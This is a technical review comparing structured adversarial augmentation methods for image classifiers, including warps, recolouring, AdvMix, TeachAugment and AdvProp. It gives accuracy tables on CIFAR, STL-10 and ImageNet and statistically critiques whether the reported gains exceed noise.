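Every network was trained with basic augmentation, which consisted of flips, random crops and a blanked-out square. Some also used AutoAugment, a set of edits chosen by an automated search, or RandAugment, which picks edits at random from a list. The researchers then warped or recoloured half of the images. Each figure is the average test accuracy of ten runs.

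| Dataset | Other augmentation | Alone | With warps | With recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Basic | 95.56% | 95.79% | 95.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment | 95.70% | 95.77% | 95.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | RandAugment | 94.95% | 93.22% | 94.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Basic | 77.41% | 76.82% | 77.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | AutoAugment | 77.41% | 77.26% | 76.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | RandAugment | 74.56% | 70.14% | 74.18% |
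| STL-10 | Basic | 84.60% | 85.41% | 86.11% |
| STL-10 | AutoAugment | 84.46% | 85.39% | 85.21% |
| STL-10 | RandAugment | 88.75% | 87.96% | 88.84% |

The best result on each dataset included recolouring. It beat the best baseline by 0.16 points on CIFAR-10, 0.04 on CIFAR-100 and 0.09 on STL-10. But recolouring worked best with AutoAugment on CIFAR-10, with basic augmentation on CIFAR-100 and with RandAugment on STL-10. Across the 18 possible comparisons, adding a structured change raised accuracy ten times and lowered it eight times.

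Adding warps to RandAugment lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 4.4 points, the largest effect in the table. RandAugment had already lowered it by nearly three points, so the combination probably distorted the images too much.

The most convincing gain is on STL-10, where adding recolouring to basic augmentation raised accuracy by 1.5 points. That fits the idea that augmentation matters most when labelled images are scarce. But RandAugment alone added 4.2 points, and combining it with recolouring gave almost no further gain.

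### Fine-tuning a trained network

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on each dataset. They used no basic augmentation and applied the structured changes to every image, because this had worked better than applying them to half.

| Dataset | No augmentation | Warps | Recolouring | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
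| CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.60% | 97.34% | 97.44% | 96.39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.68% | 85.87% | 85.25% | 84.09% | 80.38% |
| STL-10 | 97.55% | 97.61% | 97.61% | 97.32% | 97.14% |

Warps raised accuracy by 0.08, 0.19 and 0.06 points over no augmentation on the three datasets. If warps made no difference, they would still come out ahead on all three one time in eight. The result is more consistent than in the first experiment, where warps never helped on CIFAR-100. Recolouring, the better method in the first experiment, lowered accuracy on both CIFAR datasets this time.

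### Could chance explain the gains?

The gains over the best baselines trained from scratch are 16 more correctly classified images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10, 4 out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and about 7 out of 8,000 on STL-10.

An accuracy p measured on n test images has a binomial standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For CIFAR-10 at about 96%, that is 0.2 points. It describes how much the accuracy would vary from one test set to another. Averaging ten runs doesn't remove this error, because every run uses the same test images. If two methods had separate test sets, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.28 points, well above the 0.16-point gain.

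That calculation is too pessimistic because all the networks classified the same images. Most images are easy for both methods or hard for both, and these don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose b images are correct only with the first method and c only with the second. The difference is then (b − c)/n, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/n. If the methods differ on 200 images, split 108 to 92, the gain is 0.16 points with a standard error of 0.14. Averaging each image's results over ten runs would lower the error further, by smoothing out the variation when a network gets an image right in one run and wrong in the next.

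Luo and colleagues don't report the paired results or the spread between runs, so readers can't do this calculation. If each method's runs had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, training randomness alone would give the difference between two ten-run averages a standard error of about 0.07 points. The CIFAR-10 gain would be more than twice that error, and the CIFAR-100 gain well below it.

The gains also look better because the best of six new combinations is compared with the best of only three baselines on each dataset. If all nine were equally good and differed only by independent noise, a new combination would come first on any one dataset two-thirds of the time, and new combinations would come first on all three about 30% of the time. The researchers also tuned the structured changes on validation images but used fixed settings for AutoAugment and RandAugment.

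The baselines look weak. *TeachAugment* (Suzuki, 2022) lists CIFAR-100 results for a similar Wide-ResNet that correspond to 81.6% accuracy with the blanked-out square, 82.9% with AutoAugment and 83.3% with RandAugment. Luo and colleagues' figures are four to nine points lower, perhaps partly because they held back a tenth of the training images for validation. A gain of 0.04 points at that level is weak evidence about whether recolouring would improve a well-trained network.

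Their experiments also do not test the central hypothesis. They do not compare structured adversarial examples with random warps or recolourings of the same size, or with pixel-wise adversarial examples, so even a reliable gain could come simply from adding more varied images.

### Searching compared with sampling

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) made the missing comparison with a different kind of change in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*. They used StyleGAN, an image generator that controls coarse features, such as a face's pose, separately from fine ones, such as its colours. Their method AdvMix keeps the coarse features of a training image and searches for the fine features that most increase the loss. RandMix draws the fine features at random from the same generator, so the two methods differ mainly in the search.

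In one experiment, they trained a linear classifier on red, green and blue digits and varied how often the generator had seen each colour.

| Digits used to train the generator | Random colours | Worst-case colours |
|---|---|---|
| Colours equally common | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

Random sampling gave 3.5 points higher accuracy than the search when all colours were common. When green and blue were very rare, random sampling almost never produced them, but the search found them because the classifier got them wrong. This extreme case was built to show the effect. With a convolutional network and a wider range of colours, the gap was about one point or less.

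The search also did better on photographs of faces, where the classifiers had to detect a smile or one of three attributes that the paper does not name.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| Pixel-wise, limit 4/255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
| Random fine features | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
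| Worst-case fine features | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

Worst-case training raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points over ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues suspect this is because the training and test photographs differ slightly in style, which would give rare variations more weight in the test. They also write that pixel-wise training consistently lowers accuracy, but in their table, pixel-wise training with the smaller limit improved smile detection by 0.9 points.

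Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation*, report similar gains from a related method, NaTra, which edits attributes such as the direction a face points. It raised accuracy from 92.4% to 94.2% on cats and from 90.1% to 92.9% on cars. Random changes to the generator's input gave 93.3% and 90.7%. On one of five face tasks, random changes beat NaTra by 1.6 points.

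There are two reasons to be cautious about the paper's numbers. The row for a reduced version of NaTra matches AdvMix's four published face accuracies to the second decimal place, although the method and the stated dataset differ. The text also gives the improvement over pixel-wise training as about 8%, while the largest difference in the tables is 2.3 points.

### When the search destroys the picture

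An attacker can raise the loss by making the image unrecognisable, which teaches the classifier nothing useful. Suzuki used one small network to recolour the training images and another to move, stretch and turn them, training both to raise the classifier's loss. With no other constraint on these two networks, the classifier's error rose from 3.1% to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.4% to 19.4% on CIFAR-100.

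TeachAugment adds a teacher, a copy of the classifier whose weights are a running average of its recent weights. With a(x; φ) for the altered image and φ for the parameters of the two altering networks, the objective is

max over φ, min over w of the average of [ L(w, a(x; φ), y) − L(w_teacher, a(x; φ), y) ]

The best changes raise the classifier's loss but not the teacher's. An unrecognisable image raises both, so it brings no benefit. The error fell to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and 16.8% on CIFAR-100.

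That is a clear improvement over the baseline, but RandAugment gets 2.7% and 16.7% without search. On ImageNet the error rates are 22.2% for TeachAugment and 22.4% for RandAugment. Training with TeachAugment takes about three times as long as conventional training. An earlier method, Adversarial AutoAugment, has a lower published error of 20.6%, but it uses several altered copies of each image in every batch, so its advantage may not come from choosing the alterations adversarially.

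### Plausible adversarial examples as ordinary mistakes

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give a theoretical reason to expect better accuracy. They consider adversarial examples that stay on the image manifold, the set of plausible images. Such an example must fool the classifier while its original label is still the most probable. They argue that misclassifying it is just a generalisation error, the kind of mistake that test accuracy measures, because the image could occur in the data.

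To find these examples, they train an encoder and a decoder for each class. With z for an image's code, the attack then searches for

max over ζ of L(w, dec(z + ζ), y), with every entry of ζ at most η in size

One experiment used a synthetic dataset with an exactly known manifold, made up of letters in 1,000 fonts. Adding training images lowered both test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack, but barely changed the success rate of the ordinary pixel-wise attack. Training on the on-manifold examples improved test accuracy substantially, especially when there were few training images.

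The argument has a gap, because test error is an average and an attack searches for the worst case. If a network misclassifies one in a thousand plausible variants of every photograph, its test error could be as low as 0.1%, yet a thorough search would find a misclassified variant of every photograph. Removing those failures would raise ordinary accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

The benefit also depended on how well the decoder imitated real images. It was smaller on handwritten characters and disappeared on pictures of clothing. Replacing the decoder with shifts, shears, rotations and changes of scale restored the gain on both, and training on worst-case transformations improved accuracy more than training on random ones. This is the most direct evidence that structured adversarial examples help more than random augmentation, though it comes from small greyscale images. Pixel-wise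 adversarial training, by contrast, needed 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

Results on photographs are less consistent. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on examples from image generators and measured their accuracy on unaltered images.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Pixel-wise | On-manifold | Both |
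|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 98.73% | 98.63% | 98.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 80.72% | 78.93% | 79.21% |
| ImageNet | 74.72% | 73.31% | 78.10% | 77.96% |

On-manifold training lowered accuracy by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 3.4 on ImageNet. A poor generator could explain the CIFAR-10 loss, as Stutz and colleagues would predict, because its altered images can lie far from the originals. The ImageNet results may not be typical, because pixel-wise training lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points there. For comparison, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports accuracy of 63.9% for a network trained on pixel-wise attacks and 77.5% for one trained with AutoAugment.

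### Pixel-wise examples can help too

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained ImageNet networks on a mixture of clean images and pixel-wise adversarial ones. They traced the usual loss of accuracy to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different means and variances, so statistics from a mixed batch suit neither. This finding challenges the idea that accuracy falls because adversarial images are unnatural.

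AdvProp trains a network with separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images and shares all the other weights. At test time, the network keeps only the layers for clean images.

| Change in ImageNet accuracy | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training, shared normalisation | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| AdvProp | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

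The training images have the same kind of noise in both rows, so the noise's unnatural look can't be the main reason for the loss of accuracy in these networks. AdvProp's gains are also better supported than those on CIFAR. AdvProp improved every network tested, and a gain of 0.8 percentage points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images means 400 more images classified correctly.

The results partly support the capacity argument. The smallest EfficientNet did best with the weakest attack, reaching 77.6% with a limit of 1/255 and 77.1% with 4/255. The much larger B7 did better with the stronger attack, reaching 85.2% compared with 85.0% for the weaker one. Even with shared normalisation, B7 reached 85.1%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training.

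AdvProp's accuracy gains are also competitive with those from AutoAugment, which applies structured random edits to training images. On B7, AutoAugment added 0.5 points over simple preprocessing, AdvProp added 0.9, and the two together added 1.2. On the smallest network, AutoAugment added more than AdvProp.

Structured images may also need their own normalisation. When Xie and colleagues gave AutoAugment's rotated and sheared images separate normalisation layers, the smallest network's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%, while B7's didn't change. Separate layers might also reduce the accuracy lost by adding warps to RandAugment, but Luo and colleagues did not try them.

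The gains are larger on images unlike the training set, so a test of ordinary accuracy alone would miss most of the benefit. AdvProp raised B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified but difficult photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images whose texture had been replaced.

The main drawback is the extra compute. With five attack steps, each batch needs about seven forward and backward passes instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) finds that cutting AdvProp's training passes to the number used in ordinary training severely lowers its accuracy. A one-step structured example needs only one extra pass, which is the practical advantage Luo and colleagues sought, provided that the projection itself takes little compute.

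### Newer approaches

*The Power of Many* (2025) aims to keep the benefits of adversarial augmentation without attacking every image during training. It trains a separate network, the generator, to produce harmful perturbations. The classifier used to train this generator is periodically reset to random weights so that the perturbations don't exploit one particular network. The trained generator can then supply training examples for any classifier.

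The choice of which images to alter may matter as much as how to alter them. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make new versions of only the images that a network learns slowly, about 65% of the dataset in its ImageNet experiment. The paper reports that this improves accuracy more than altering every image does, and takes less computation.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) tests augmentations on corrupted images, adversarial attacks and shifts between visual domains. Every method that had some chance of producing images close to the original did better overall than training without augmentation. Applying structured changes to half of the images meets this condition because the other half stay close to the originals. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound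 Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) also reports a benefit for audio recordings that differ from the training data.

The loss of clean accuracy from pixel-wise adversarial training is shrinking. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal, and raises both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These gains are relative to other adversarially trained networks, so they don't show that the new networks have higher clean accuracy than ordinarily trained ones.
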